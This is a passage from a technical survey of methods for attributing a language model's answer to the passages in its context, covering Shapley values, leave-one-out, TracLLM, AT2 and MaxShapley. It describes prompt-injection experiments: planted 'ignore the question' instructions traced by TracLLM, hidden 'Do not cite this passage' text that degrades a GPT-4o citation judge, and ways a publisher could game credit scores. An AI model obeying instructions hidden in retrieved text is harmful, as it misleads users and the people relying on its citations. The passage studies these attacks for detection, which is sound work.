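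where the binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of that size. With ten sources, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has about 0.0014, which is 70 times less. When Kernel SHAP picks subsets at random in proportion to these weights, about 39% of them contain one or nine sources. With fair coin flips, only 2% do.

The formula divides by zero for the empty context and the full one, so their weights are infinite. In practice, as Covert and Lee (2020) explain in *Improving KernelSHAP*, this forces the fitted formula to match v exactly in those two contexts. For the duplicates, it gives

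$$\hat{v} = 0.1 + 0.4\,x_A + 0.4\,x_B$$

This correctly predicts 0.1 for the empty context and 0.9 for the full one, so it no longer produces the impossible 1.1. However, it predicts 0.5 for either passage alone, when the actual probability is 0.9. The two-step question has exactly the same formula, including the intercept, although its actual probability with one passage is 0.1. Even a user who sees the whole formula can't distinguish the two cases without comparing its predictions with real runs.

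Leave-one-out scores come from the same kind of fit, using only the full context and the contexts with one source missing. This gives n + 1 results and n + 1 unknowns, so the formula matches every result exactly, and its weights are the leave-one-out scores. The three scores therefore differ only in which contexts the formula is fitted to.

| Score | Contexts that count in the fit |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The full context and those with one source missing |
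| Banzhaf value | All contexts equally |
| Shapley value | The empty and full contexts exactly, and small and large ones more than middling ones |

Choosing a score therefore means choosing which changes to the context to explain. Finding out what would happen if a search engine had missed one passage requires contexts close to the full one. Testing whether a passage could support the answer without the others also requires small contexts. The scale also matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that the correctness of Kernel SHAP depends on its value function.

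Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite's fitting method with Kernel SHAP's. Removing the sources that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer more than removing those that Kernel SHAP ranked highest, especially when both methods had few runs. One possible reason is that many of Kernel SHAP's runs keep almost all of the sentences or almost none. With 98 sentences, about a fifth of its random contexts would leave out just one sentence or contain just one, and that sentence usually doesn't affect the answer.

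### Finding the most damaging documents

Nematov and colleagues compared the scores on inputs small enough to compute exact Shapley values. They took 100 questions each from Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and paired each question with ten documents. Five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but didn't help, and one was irrelevant. They used three small models, Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, to answer the questions. The value function was the log-probability of the original answer.

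The first test measured how closely the methods that need less computation matched the exact Shapley values. With 100 runs, the scores from Kernel SHAP and ContextCite both correlated with the exact values at above 0.95. Because ContextCite's fit approximates Banzhaf values, its result suggests that Banzhaf and Shapley values seldom differ much in contexts like these. The rankings agreed less closely. Kendall's tau was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions, perhaps because several of the ten documents had scores near zero and their order was mostly noise.

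High agreement with Shapley values is useful only if those values are informative, so a second experiment used a more direct test. For each question, Nematov and colleagues tried removing every possible set of two, three, four or five documents to find the set whose removal lowered the log-probability most. They then measured what share of the documents in that set each method ranked at the top. The table gives the results for two documents, where random guessing would score 0.20. The number of runs for leave-one-out includes the run with the full context.

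| Method | Runs | Qwen 3B, Natural Questions | Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | Llama 8B, Natural Questions | Llama 8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

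For Llama 8B on Natural Questions, ContextCite with 100 runs scored 0.82 and exact Shapley values scored 0.79. The difference is six documents out of 200, which could easily be chance. There is also no reason to expect exact Shapley values to score higher, because they average a document's effect over contexts of every size, while this test covers only contexts with two documents missing.

Leave-one-out scored 0.62 in the same test and clearly trailed with all three models on Natural Questions. Overlap between the documents probably explains much of the gap. If two documents contain the same fact, removing both may do the most damage, but each has a leave-one-out score near zero. But this weakness depends heavily on the documents. On BioASQ, leave-one-out came much closer, and with Llama and Mistral it beat the 32-run version of ContextCite while using about a third as many runs.

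A likely explanation for the success of Kernel SHAP and ContextCite is that both test many combinations of documents, so they can detect a document whose effect appears only when others are missing. Nematov and colleagues instead attribute the success to the methods' linear models, which "uphold the additivity axiom". This can't be the reason, because exact Shapley values and leave-one-out scores also satisfy the axiom.

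The test also starts with sets of two documents, which leaves out the single-document case. Leave-one-out can't fail there, because its score is by definition the damage that removing the document does. To find the most damaging pair among ten documents, one can remove each of the 45 possible pairs. This always finds the right pair and takes fewer than half as many runs as the 100-run methods. Estimated scores become worthwhile when there are too many combinations to try, as in a context of 98 sentences, which has 4,753 pairs.

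## Getting scores with fewer model runs

Leave-one-out takes 11 runs of the model to score ten passages, and exact Shapley values take 1,024. Scoring sentences instead of passages raises both numbers. The HotpotQA questions in *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) come with 41 sentences of context on average. At that length, leave-one-out takes 42 runs and exact Shapley values take about 2.2 trillion.

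In leave-one-out, each run reads nearly the whole context again, so a longer context means both more runs and more text per run. With 41 sentences, the model reads 40 sentences 41 times, or 1,640 sentences in all. Doubling the length of the context therefore roughly quadruples the computation. An experimenter can reduce the computation per run, do fewer runs or, in the extreme case, predict the scores without removing anything.

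### AttriBoT: shortcuts to leave-one-out

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out scores with several shortcuts, which an experimenter can combine. The safest reuses earlier computation. The numbers a language model computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the experimenter deletes the 30th of 41 sentences, the numbers for the first 29 stay the same, so the program can store them once and resume at the 31st. Averaged over all the sentences, this skips about half the work. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.6 times, with only tiny rounding errors. This shortcut helps ContextCite much less, because three quarters of its random contexts lack at least one of the first two sentences.

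Another shortcut removes whole paragraphs first. The program keeps the few paragraphs whose removal does the most damage, discards the rest, and then removes the remaining sentences one at a time. Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of four sentences each and the program keeps two paragraphs. It needs ten paragraph removals and eight sentence removals instead of 40 sentence removals, and the eight sentence removals use a much shorter prompt. Measured by the number of context sentences processed across all runs, the computation falls by a factor of 3.75.

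This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 70B, the two correlated at 0.97. But the assumption fails when the text repeats a fact. If two sentences in one paragraph state the same fact, the paragraph scores high while each sentence scores near zero, so the program picks the right paragraph but finds no high-scoring sentence in it. If the copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score near zero and the program may discard both.

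Having a smaller model score the large model's answer reduces computation the most. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama in place of the 70-billion one cuts computation about ninefold, and its scores correlated with the large model's at 0.94. A 1-billion-parameter model cuts it about seventyfold, with a correlation of 0.88. The corresponding r² values are 0.88 and 0.77, far above the 0.451 that Chlenski and colleagues found for a typical pair of models. One likely reason is that these models belong to the same family, since smaller models from other families did somewhat worse.

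The small model can also shortlist sentences for the large model to score. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept ten sentences per question, its shortlists included 85% of the sentences that had unusually high scores with the large model, so this method would miss the other 15%.

Together, the shortcuts can make attribution over 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. At the 300-fold speed-up, agreement with the sentences labeled as necessary in HotpotQA fell by only about 10%.

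AttriBoT also came closer to the large model's leave-one-out scores than ContextCite, which used far more computation. However, the comparison favours AttriBoT because ContextCite's weights approximate Banzhaf values, so they would differ from leave-one-out scores even with unlimited runs.

### MExGen: from documents down to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the coarse-to-fine idea with a tool called MExGen. It scores documents or paragraphs first, splits only the most important ones into sentences, and can continue down to phrases and words. Suppose a context has five documents, each with ten 20-word sentences. Removing each word in turn would take 1,000 runs. Testing the five documents, then the ten sentences of the highest-scoring document, then the 20 words of its highest-scoring sentence would take 35.

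AttriBoT discards the paragraphs it doesn't select, but MExGen can keep them in the prompt as single large units. The MExGen paper gives the example of a question about where Beyoncé was born, in which one sentence of her biography stays whole and the next is split into pieces such as "Born" and "in Houston". Because the other text stays in the prompt, the scores still describe the original context, but the prompts don't get shorter.

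At each level, MExGen uses scoring methods whose number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. One is leave-one-out. Another, C-LIME, fits a linear formula much as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at a time and uses about five or ten runs per unit. If a fact appears in more units than C-LIME ever removes at once, some copy always remains and the fact looks unimportant.

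In tests on summarization and question answering, MExGen was better than other tools at finding the parts of the input that most affected the output. It was also better at this than language models that explained their own answers, including DeepSeek-V3.

### TracLLM: searching long contexts

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, search contexts of up to hundreds of passages for the K that contributed most to an answer. K is usually five. The search has four steps:

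1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than K groups of passages.
2. Score each group as if it were a single source, for instance with estimated Shapley values.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and drop the others from the prompt.
4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2, until only K single passages are left.

With 200 passages, TracLLM's search starts with eight groups of 25 and ends after six rounds, having scored at most 58 groups. Shapley estimates usually average over a random sample of the orders in which sources can be added, with one model run for each source added. With 20 orders, this takes 4,000 runs for 200 separate passages but at most about 1,160 for TracLLM's groups. TracLLM's prompts also get shorter each round.

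TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of the gains recorded for each group. In the two-step question, passage A has a Shapley value of 0.4, but the average of its largest gains is 0.8. This makes influential passages easier to spot, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect of the context. The duplicates also get 0.8 each, so the scores still don't distinguish the two cases. TracLLM's final score for a passage is the highest of this average, twice the leave-one-out score, and the probability of the answer given that passage alone.

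Wang and colleagues tested whether the method could find malicious text they had planted. In one test, they inserted the same false instruction five times into stories of about 18,000 words, divided into 100-word passages. In another, they took questions from Natural Questions, added five false texts per question to a database, and retrieved 50 texts for each question. The table shows each method's precision (the share of the passages it picked that were malicious) and average time per answer with Llama 3.1 8B.

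| Method | Stories, precision | Stories, seconds | Natural Questions, precision | Natural Questions, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.95 | 5 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.21 | 464 | 0.24 | 33 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.78 | 648 | 0.83 | 180 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.93 | 4,280 | 0.89 | 304 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 645 | 0.89 | 144 |

TracLLM was as precise as the Shapley estimates and took about half the time on Natural Questions and about a seventh of the time on the stories. Its speed advantage grows with longer contexts. For a context of 40,000 words, Shapley took 18 times as long, although Wang and colleagues measured this on a single example.

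Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others in place. Testing each passage alone takes as many runs, but on the stories it was 86 times faster than leave-one-out because the model processes only 100 words per run instead of the whole story.

Testing each passage alone was also nearly as precise as TracLLM, because each planted text could usually produce the false answer by itself. TracLLM is worth the extra computation when the false answer depends on several texts together. In one experiment, the attack needed two texts. One stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea." and the other was an instruction to ignore the question and output Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM found 95% of the malicious passages, while testing passages alone found 14%. It would be sensible to test each passage alone first, which takes seconds, and to run the longer search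 if none of them reproduces the answer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that with exact Shapley values the search always succeeds if the answer needs every one of a set of up to K passages, or if any one of them is enough. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two, such as a two-step question where the context states the first fact twice and the second once.

### AT2: learning what attention reveals

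AttriBoT, MExGen and TracLLM need new model runs for each answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* presents AT2, which does almost all its runs in advance. It relies on the model's attention weights, which come from many separate components called heads. Some heads are much more informative than others. For example, on a question about the shortest field goal that Neil Rackers kicked in an American football game, one head links the answer to the lengths of his three field goals, while two others link it mostly to unrelated text. Averaging all the heads works for some models and fails badly for others.

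AT2 gives each head its own coefficient:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

Here aₕ,ᵢ is head h's attention to source i while the model writes the answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. To find the coefficients, the researchers ran each of 2,000 examples 32 times with random parts of the text masked. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the answer changed.

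Training AT2 takes about 64,000 model runs, but scoring a new answer afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite uses 32 runs per answer, so it would reach 64,000 runs after 2,000 answers. AT2 therefore makes sense for a system that answers thousands of questions a day, but makes little sense for someone who wants to explain only a few answers.

AT2 was about as accurate as ContextCite's fitting method when that method used many runs per answer. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a developer may need to train AT2 only once for each model. But AT2 needs the attention weights, which aren't available for closed models. Its scores are also predictions, made without removing any of the context. Removing the top-ranked sentences and scoring the answer again would check the prediction with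 one or two runs.

### Sketching: a guarantee for very long prompts

None of these shortcuts has a guarantee of how close its scores are to the exact leave-one-out scores. Liaw and colleagues do prove one for their method, which holds if the model meets a condition called stability.

One method gives each token an adjustable masking level instead of deleting it. At 0 the token is fully present, at 1 the model ignores it, and in between the model gives it partial attention. The log-probability of the answer changes smoothly with these levels, so a Taylor series around the full context can approximate it. The first-order terms measure how fast the log-probability starts to change as each token is masked, and one forward and one backward pass through the model give these terms for all tokens.

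A leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing a token completely, so the higher-order terms matter too. The method estimates them by changing the strength of all the tokens at once in random directions and measuring how the first-order terms respond. Each measurement, called a sketch, contains some information about every token. Finally, the method removes the tokens with the least certain estimates one at a time and measures their effects exactly.

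Stability means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly:

$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1$$

T⁽ʳ⁾ contains all the terms of order r, which describe the joint effects of up to r tokens, and the left-hand side is the square root of the sum of their squares. The limit α(B) must not grow with the length of the prompt. If the condition holds, all the leave-one-out estimates have an error of at most about ε, with 99% probability, after a number of calls proportional to

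$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The length of the prompt doesn't appear in this formula. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the same kinds of measurement can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

However, the constant is large. With the values used in the proof, reaching an ε of 0.01 with a 99% chance of success takes more than 110,000 calls. Removing each token in turn would take fewer calls unless the prompt had more tokens than that, and each sketch takes more computation than an ordinary run. Proofs often use larger constants than necessary, so the method may need far fewer calls in practice.

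The experiments hardly test this. Liaw and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters and one prompt with 12 short paragraphs, only one of which answered the question. They measured that paragraph's effect exactly, then kept it in the prompt and sketched the other 11. The Taylor terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an older kind of sketch. But exact leave-one-out takes only 13 runs with 12 sources, and they acknowledge that it may be faster than their method. Nobody has yet shown that stability holds for the long prompts where the method would save time.

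### MaxShapley: exact values for judged support

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid rerunning the model by changing what the score measures. They want to pay publishers whose pages contribute to AI-written search answers. After the search engine has produced its answer, a language model splits the answer into key points and judges how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is then

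$$V(S) = \sum_{j} w_j \max_{i \in S} u_{ij}$$

where uᵢⱼ is the support that source i gives to key point j, and wⱼ is the weight of that point. Only the best source for each point counts.

This formula makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose three sources have support scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 for a point. The first two both provide support up to 0.5, so they split that part and get 0.25 each. Only the first provides the remaining 0.4, so its total is 0.65, and the third gets nothing. The program repeats this for every point and adds up each source's results. With six sources and three key points, it needs 18 judgements, which it can combine into fewer calls.

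Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on about 300 questions with six sources each. On MuSiQue, a set of two-step questions, its top sources overlapped closely with those people had marked as relevant (0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values by rerunning the model, and Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

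Neither comparison tests whether the search engine's model used a source. One uses people's relevance labels, and the other uses exact Shapley values based on a judge's grades for the quality of new answers written from each subset of the sources. MaxShapley takes only the question, the sources and the finished answer as input, so its scores are a form of corroborative attribution. In the already-known case, the passage about Paris gets full credit although it had no effect on the answer. A page that caused the answer may get no credit if the model misread it.

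The formula also handles joint dependence poorly, because it never gives two sources together a higher value for a key point than the better one alone. If the answer to the two-step question is just "sunny", it has only one key point, and the passage about the weather in Savrak may get most of the credit, even though the model couldn't have answered without the passage that names the capital.

Support is a reasonable measure for payments meant to replace lost visits, since a reader could have found the answer on the publisher's page whether or not the model used it. If the payments are fees for using the text, basing them on MaxShapley scores can reward publishers whose pages had no influence on the answer and miss some whose pages did.

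Publishers would also have a reason to manipulate the scores, and a judge that reads the sources may follow instructions hidden in them. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o cite the texts behind false answers to Natural Questions. Adding instructions such as "Do not cite this passage" to the malicious texts cut GPT-4o's precision from 0.88 to 0.50. A publisher could similarly try adding an instruction to cite its text.

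A publisher could gain credit by duplicating its page, even with an honest judge. If two publishers support a point equally well, each gets half the credit. If one gets a second copy of its page into the search results, each of the three pages gets a third, so that publisher's share rises to two thirds. Grouping near-identical pages before scoring, as RAGonite does, would remove most of this advantage.

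## Sources that repeat or depend on one another

A search step fetches every passage for the same question, so the passages tend to overlap. Randl and colleagues call it unrealistic to treat them as independent, but a list of separate scores encourages readers to do so. Shapley values, for instance, are 0.4 for every passage in both the duplicates case and the two-step question. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to measure how the effect of one source changes when another is present.

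### The interaction between two sources

For two passages, A and B, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between sources A and B is what B adds when A is already in the prompt, v(AB) − v(A), minus what B adds to an empty prompt, v(B) − v(∅). If B duplicates A, it adds 0.8 to an empty prompt and nothing when A is already there, so the interaction is −0.8. In the two-step question, B adds nothing by itself and 0.8 after A, so the interaction is +0.8. A negative value means redundancy and a positive one means joint dependence.

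In a fifth common case, each document supports a different part of the answer. For example, one question in Nematov and colleagues' paper asks for the professions of two invented people, Elara Vayne and Jax Korden, who are covered in separate documents. Suppose each half of the answer has a probability of 0.9 with its document and 0.1 without it. The table adds this case to the other four and gives the interaction on two scales.

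| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction, probability | Interaction, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.20 |
| Two-step question | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.20 |
| Separate halves | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | +0.64 | 0 |
| Sole source | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Already known | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

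The log scale is better for answers with several parts. In the separate-halves case, each document makes the answer nine times as likely whether or not the other is present, and the interaction is zero only on the log scale. The interaction is also zero in the last two rows, so it can supplement the scores of single sources but not replace them.

With only two sources, the three measures are tied together:

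$$\text{LOO}_A = \phi_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_{AB}$$

For the duplicates this gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and for the two-step question 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so reporting leave-one-out scores next to Shapley values was enough to tell the four small cases apart. With ten sources, a gap between a passage's two scores still suggests that the passage interacts with another source, but doesn't show which one.

With more than two sources, the measured interaction between a pair also depends on what else is in the prompt during the test. Suppose there are three copies of a passage. The interaction between the first two is −0.8 when measured from an empty context, but 0 when measured from the full context, because the third copy alone keeps the answer at 0.9. If a question instead has three necessary steps, each pair shows no interaction from an empty context, since two steps are as useless as none, and an interaction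 of +0.8 from the full context.

The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possible backgrounds:

$$\Delta_{ij}^{\text{Sh}} = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\bigr]$$

For the three copies, the index gives −0.4, halfway between the two results. *MultiSHAP* (2025) uses the index to study how image regions and words interact in models that handle both. It divides the index by two, so its figures are half as large.

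Measuring every pair from a single background takes one run for that background, one for each source and one for each pair. That is 56 runs for ten passages, 862 for 41 sentences and 4,852 for 98 sentences. The exact index needs a run for every subset, or 1,024 runs for ten passages, but an experimenter who has computed exact Shapley values already has those results. For longer contexts, an experimenter can save runs by scoring the sources first and testing pairs only among the top few. Testing every pair among five sources takes 16 runs. Leave-one-out scores are a poor way to choose those sources because they are close to zero for the duplicates that the test is meant to find.

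### Documents with a known relationship

Nematov and colleagues tested how attribution methods handle such relationships with documents that contained only fictional facts. They used chatbots to draft 20 sets of questions and documents for each of three types (duplicates, separate halves and two-step questions), then checked them by hand. Each question came with ten documents, two useful ones followed by eight unhelpful ones. The model answered each question twice, with the two useful documents swapped the second time.

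Nematov and colleagues found that the first of two duplicate documents consistently got the higher score, and that swapping the documents reversed the result. They call this a position bias, which suggests a fault in the scoring, but in their own example the difference seems to come from the model's answer, which used the wording of whichever document came first. The question in that example is about the traditional greeting in a place called Blimpton. One document describes "touching elbows while saying" a phrase, and the other an "elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase".

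Because v measures the probability of the original answer's exact words, the document containing those words scores higher. The model apparently tended to copy from whichever document came first, and the scores correctly reflected this. This example suggests that the scores can help identify which of two paraphrased duplicates the model drew on, but they couldn't if the duplicates were identical or the answer were a single number. An experimenter who cares only about the fact, not its phrasing, could score a short answer that both documents share.

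In the two-step questions, every method scored the document that states the answer higher than the one that leads to it. One question asks for the salary of the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon. Document A says Lyra Vael is widely considered the most popular actor, and document B says Lyra Vael earns about 50 million credits per major project. B scored higher in either order, and average scores showed the same pattern for all three models tested. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods underestimate A, because answering the question requires both documents.

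But the scores may describe the model correctly. If the other eight documents have no effect, B's score minus A's is v(B) − v(A) for both Shapley values and leave-one-out scores. So a higher score for B means that B alone made the answer more likely than A alone did. This is plausible because B names a well-paid star and gives the only salary the model is shown, so the model could guess that the star is the actor in question. If B alone raised the probability to 0.5, the Shapley values would be 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B.

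*Learning What Matters* (2026), a study of how to prune long contexts, describes the same behavior, in which the model often copies the only remaining value when the rest of a chain of facts is hidden. In the Aethelon example, the interaction would still be +0.4, which would show that the two documents work together even though their scores are unequal. A developer who wants to find every link in a chain needs the interaction as well as the scores, because the answer can still depend on A when A's score is low.

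Nematov and colleagues also write that the documents' utility values alone can't distinguish separate halves from duplicates, because in both cases one document scores high and the other slightly lower. This is true when each document has a single score, but the values v assigns to sets of documents can distinguish the two cases, since the interaction on their log-probability scale should be near zero for separate halves and clearly negative for duplicates. The runs used to calculate their exact Shapley values would be enough to compute this interaction.

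### Removing two passages at once

Jain and Vedam took 51 HotpotQA questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. They removed one passage, then the other, then both, and compared Qwen-3 8B's answers with the correct ones. Average F1 fell by 0.205 and 0.186 when they removed one passage at a time, and by 0.493 when they removed both.

Starting from the full context, the interaction is the sum of the two single drops minus the joint drop:

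$$0.205 + 0.186 - 0.493 = -0.102$$

So on average the passages were somewhat redundant, even though the benchmark's questions are supposed to need both. In seven of the 51 questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. One of these questions asks for the name of a book series. The model answered correctly when either the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles* was removed, but named a different series when both were removed.

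In these seven questions, either article was enough to support the answer, as in the duplicates case. Jain and Vedam call these cases strongly complementary and take them as a sign that the passages are jointly necessary. But if the model had needed both articles, removing either one would have broken the answer, and removing the second would have done no further damage. Jain and Vedam are right that testing one passage at a time understates how much the model depends on the retrieved text, and here it would have suggested no dependence at all.

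The average of −0.102 probably combines redundancy in some questions with true joint dependence in others, and the two partly cancel out. With only 51 questions, the share of clearly redundant cases could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. Removing two of five passages also shortens the prompt more than removing one does, and no comparison run removed two unimportant passages. The placebo tests described earlier suggest that the shorter prompt matters little, but they mostly involved smaller deletions.

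### One fact in several places

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in long documents such as financial filings and research reports. One of their questions is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the source, but the 92% figure also appears in the text of that page and in both a chart and a sentence on page 34. Hiding the page 7 chart therefore leaves the number in three other places.

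Three questions are easy to confuse in a masking test: whether the answer changes when one place is hidden, whether it changes when every copy of the fact is hidden, and which copy the model read. Hiding one place answers only the first question and hiding every copy answers the second, but neither shows which copy the model read.

Yuan and colleagues chose 157 facts, of which 59 had copies elsewhere and 98 did not. Nearly all the tests used six pages per question, always including the listed page and, if there was one, a page with a copy. Three models read images of the pages, with grey boxes over the hidden lines, and a fourth read the text. Among the questions each model had answered correctly, the researchers counted how often the answer stayed correct when only the listed place was hidden but not when every copy was hidden too. In those cases, hiding only the listed place does not reveal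 that the model depends on the fact.

| Model | Correct answers, fact with copies | Dependence missed | Answers that survive hiding the listed place, fact without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 55% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 56% | 11% |

The samples are small and Yuan and colleagues chose the facts for this test, so the percentages are rough. The effect is still hard to dispute, because hiding random lines of the same total area changed at most about 10% of the answers, while the lowest bound of any confidence interval for missed dependence is above 22%. The last column should ideally be near zero. It is high for GPT-6.1 Sol mostly because the fact was still readable somewhere, such as in a picture, or because the model could recall the document.

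This problem is more common in some kinds of document than in others. In a sample of 154 questions about long documents, 19.5% involved a fact with an exact copy outside the listed places. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the labelling, but two people who rechecked a subset found some copies it had missed, so the true share may be closer to 30%. In a pooled sample, the figure was 54% for financial reports, which restate numbers in several statements, and 4% for tutorial slides. A retrieval step doesn't filter out these copies. For half of the questions with a copy on another page, the top five pages from a keyword search included both the listed page and a copy.

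ContextCite, which removes many random parts at once, does better than removing text from one place, but it still splits the credit among copies. With 128 runs per answer, a listed passage with copies scored about a third as high as one without, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies' scores added up to roughly the score of a single uncopied passage, but each was low enough that a user who read only the top few sources might have missed the passage. Individual scores also changed a good deal between 64 and 128 runs, so only the averages are reliable.

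Wrongly judging evidence unnecessary can lead a system to withhold correct answers. A method called EVICT hides the region that a model cites. If the answer stays the same, EVICT assumes the model wasn't using the document and withholds the answer. Yuan and colleagues estimate that, even if Qwen2.5-VL always cited the listed place, this test would reject 86% of its correct answers when the relevant fact appears more than once, compared with 16% when it appears only once.

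### How a score changes with the other passages and the model

These experiments also show how much the measured usefulness of a passage depends on the other passages retrieved with it. For Qwen3-4B, hiding the listed place lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points when the copies were visible and by 56 when they were already hidden, although the passage, question and model were the same. In Jain and Vedam's test, removing the first supporting passage lowered F1 by 0.205 when the second was present and by 0.307 when it was not. A passage's score can therefore fall by half because a search engine returns one more copy of the same fact.

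The score also depends on which model reads the passages. In *Preference Is Not Intervention*, Zhou (2026) gave nine models the same 100 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with the same eight passages for each question. Zhou then removed the passages one at a time and compared the models' answers with the correct ones. Retrieval raised every model's average F1, by 0.17 to 0.39, but removing a single passage changed F1 in only 13% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. Overlap between passages probably explains some of the cases with no change, but many of the passages may have been irrelevant.

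When removing a passage affected at least one of two models, it affected only one of them 72% of the time. When it affected both, it helped one and hurt the other in 33% of cases. Random variation is unlikely to be the main reason for these differences, because when Zhou ran one model twice on the same inputs, the direction of the effect was the same for 107 of the 109 passages that had an effect in both runs. The models also didn't differ mainly in overall sensitivity, since the choice of model alone explained only 0.4% of the variation in the effects, while the combination of model and question explained 29.8%.

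One model may need a passage that another can do without, so a passage labelled "redundant" in one system should be tested again in the next. Zhou's study can't show how the effect of a passage changes with the other passages in the prompt, because it tested passages on their own only on other datasets. One more run per passage, with only that passage in the prompt, would allow a direct comparison, because Zhou had already run each question without any passages.

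### Grouping copies and removing them together

The simplest remedy is to merge similar passages before scoring, as RAGonite does with its clusters. This works well for near-identical web pages. But two passages can state the same fact and have little else in common, such as a weather report on Suvsambil and a long travel guide that mentions the sunshine once. A similarity measure would keep them apart, and the redundancy would remain. If a looser threshold merged them, the guide's other facts would share the weather report's score. Charts are even harder to match with the text that repeats them. More than half of the questions with copies in Yuan and colleagues' main sample involved a copy in a different form, typically a sentence that repeats a value from a chart.

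Yuan and colleagues therefore group by fact. In their procedure, a model that can read images does the following:

1. It looks at the place under test and writes down the fact it supplies, along with the key numbers or names.
2. A search collects other blocks of text that contain these numbers or names, or that closely match the fact.
3. The model checks whether each block states the same fact by itself.
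4. The experimenter hides the original place and all the confirmed copies together, and runs the question again.

The table compares this with both simpler and more laborious options. It gives the percentage of correct answers that remained. Lower is better, down to the level in the last row, where the experimenters hid every copy they had marked in advance.

| Hidden text | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B (text) |
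|---|---|---|---|
| The listed place only | 86 | 77 | 76 |
| Listed place and confirmed copies | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Listed place and every block with a key number or name | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| Listed place and all marked copies | 24 | 23 | 20 |

The procedure closes 78% of the gap between hiding one place and hiding all the marked copies. Hiding an equal amount of unrelated text made almost no difference, so deleting more text can't by itself explain the improvement. The procedure's weak point is finding the copies. It detected only about half of the pages that contained one, and "41%" on another page may refer to something else.

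Skipping the check in step 3 removes the answer more thoroughly, but only 27% of the extra blocks it hides are real copies, versus 61% with the check. It also hides three times as much text and changes more answers whose facts have no copies. That may be acceptable for a quick test of whether an answer depends on the document at all, but the check is worth the additional calls when the goal is to find out which text the answer depends on.

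An experimenter who can't identify the copies in advance can search for them by removing passages in pairs or larger sets, as RAGE does. This finds redundancy of any kind, including passages that suggest the same answer in different ways, but the amount of computation required grows quickly.

Removing sets of passages also has a limit, however many sets are tried. Abbas and colleagues point out that a model that loses a passage may produce the same fact from its remaining sources or from memory. Memory then acts as another copy of the fact, which the experimenter can't remove by editing the prompt.

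### RISE: credit for what nothing else supplies

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose to deal with repetition through the score itself. Their method, RISE, credits a source only for information about the output that the rest of the context can't supply:

$$u_i = I(C_i;\, Y \mid C_{-i}), \qquad \text{RISE}_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

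Here Cᵢ is source i, C₋ᵢ is all the other sources, and Y is the model's output. The conditional mutual information, I, measures how much knowing source i reduces uncertainty about the output when the other sources are already known. The second formula turns the results into shares.

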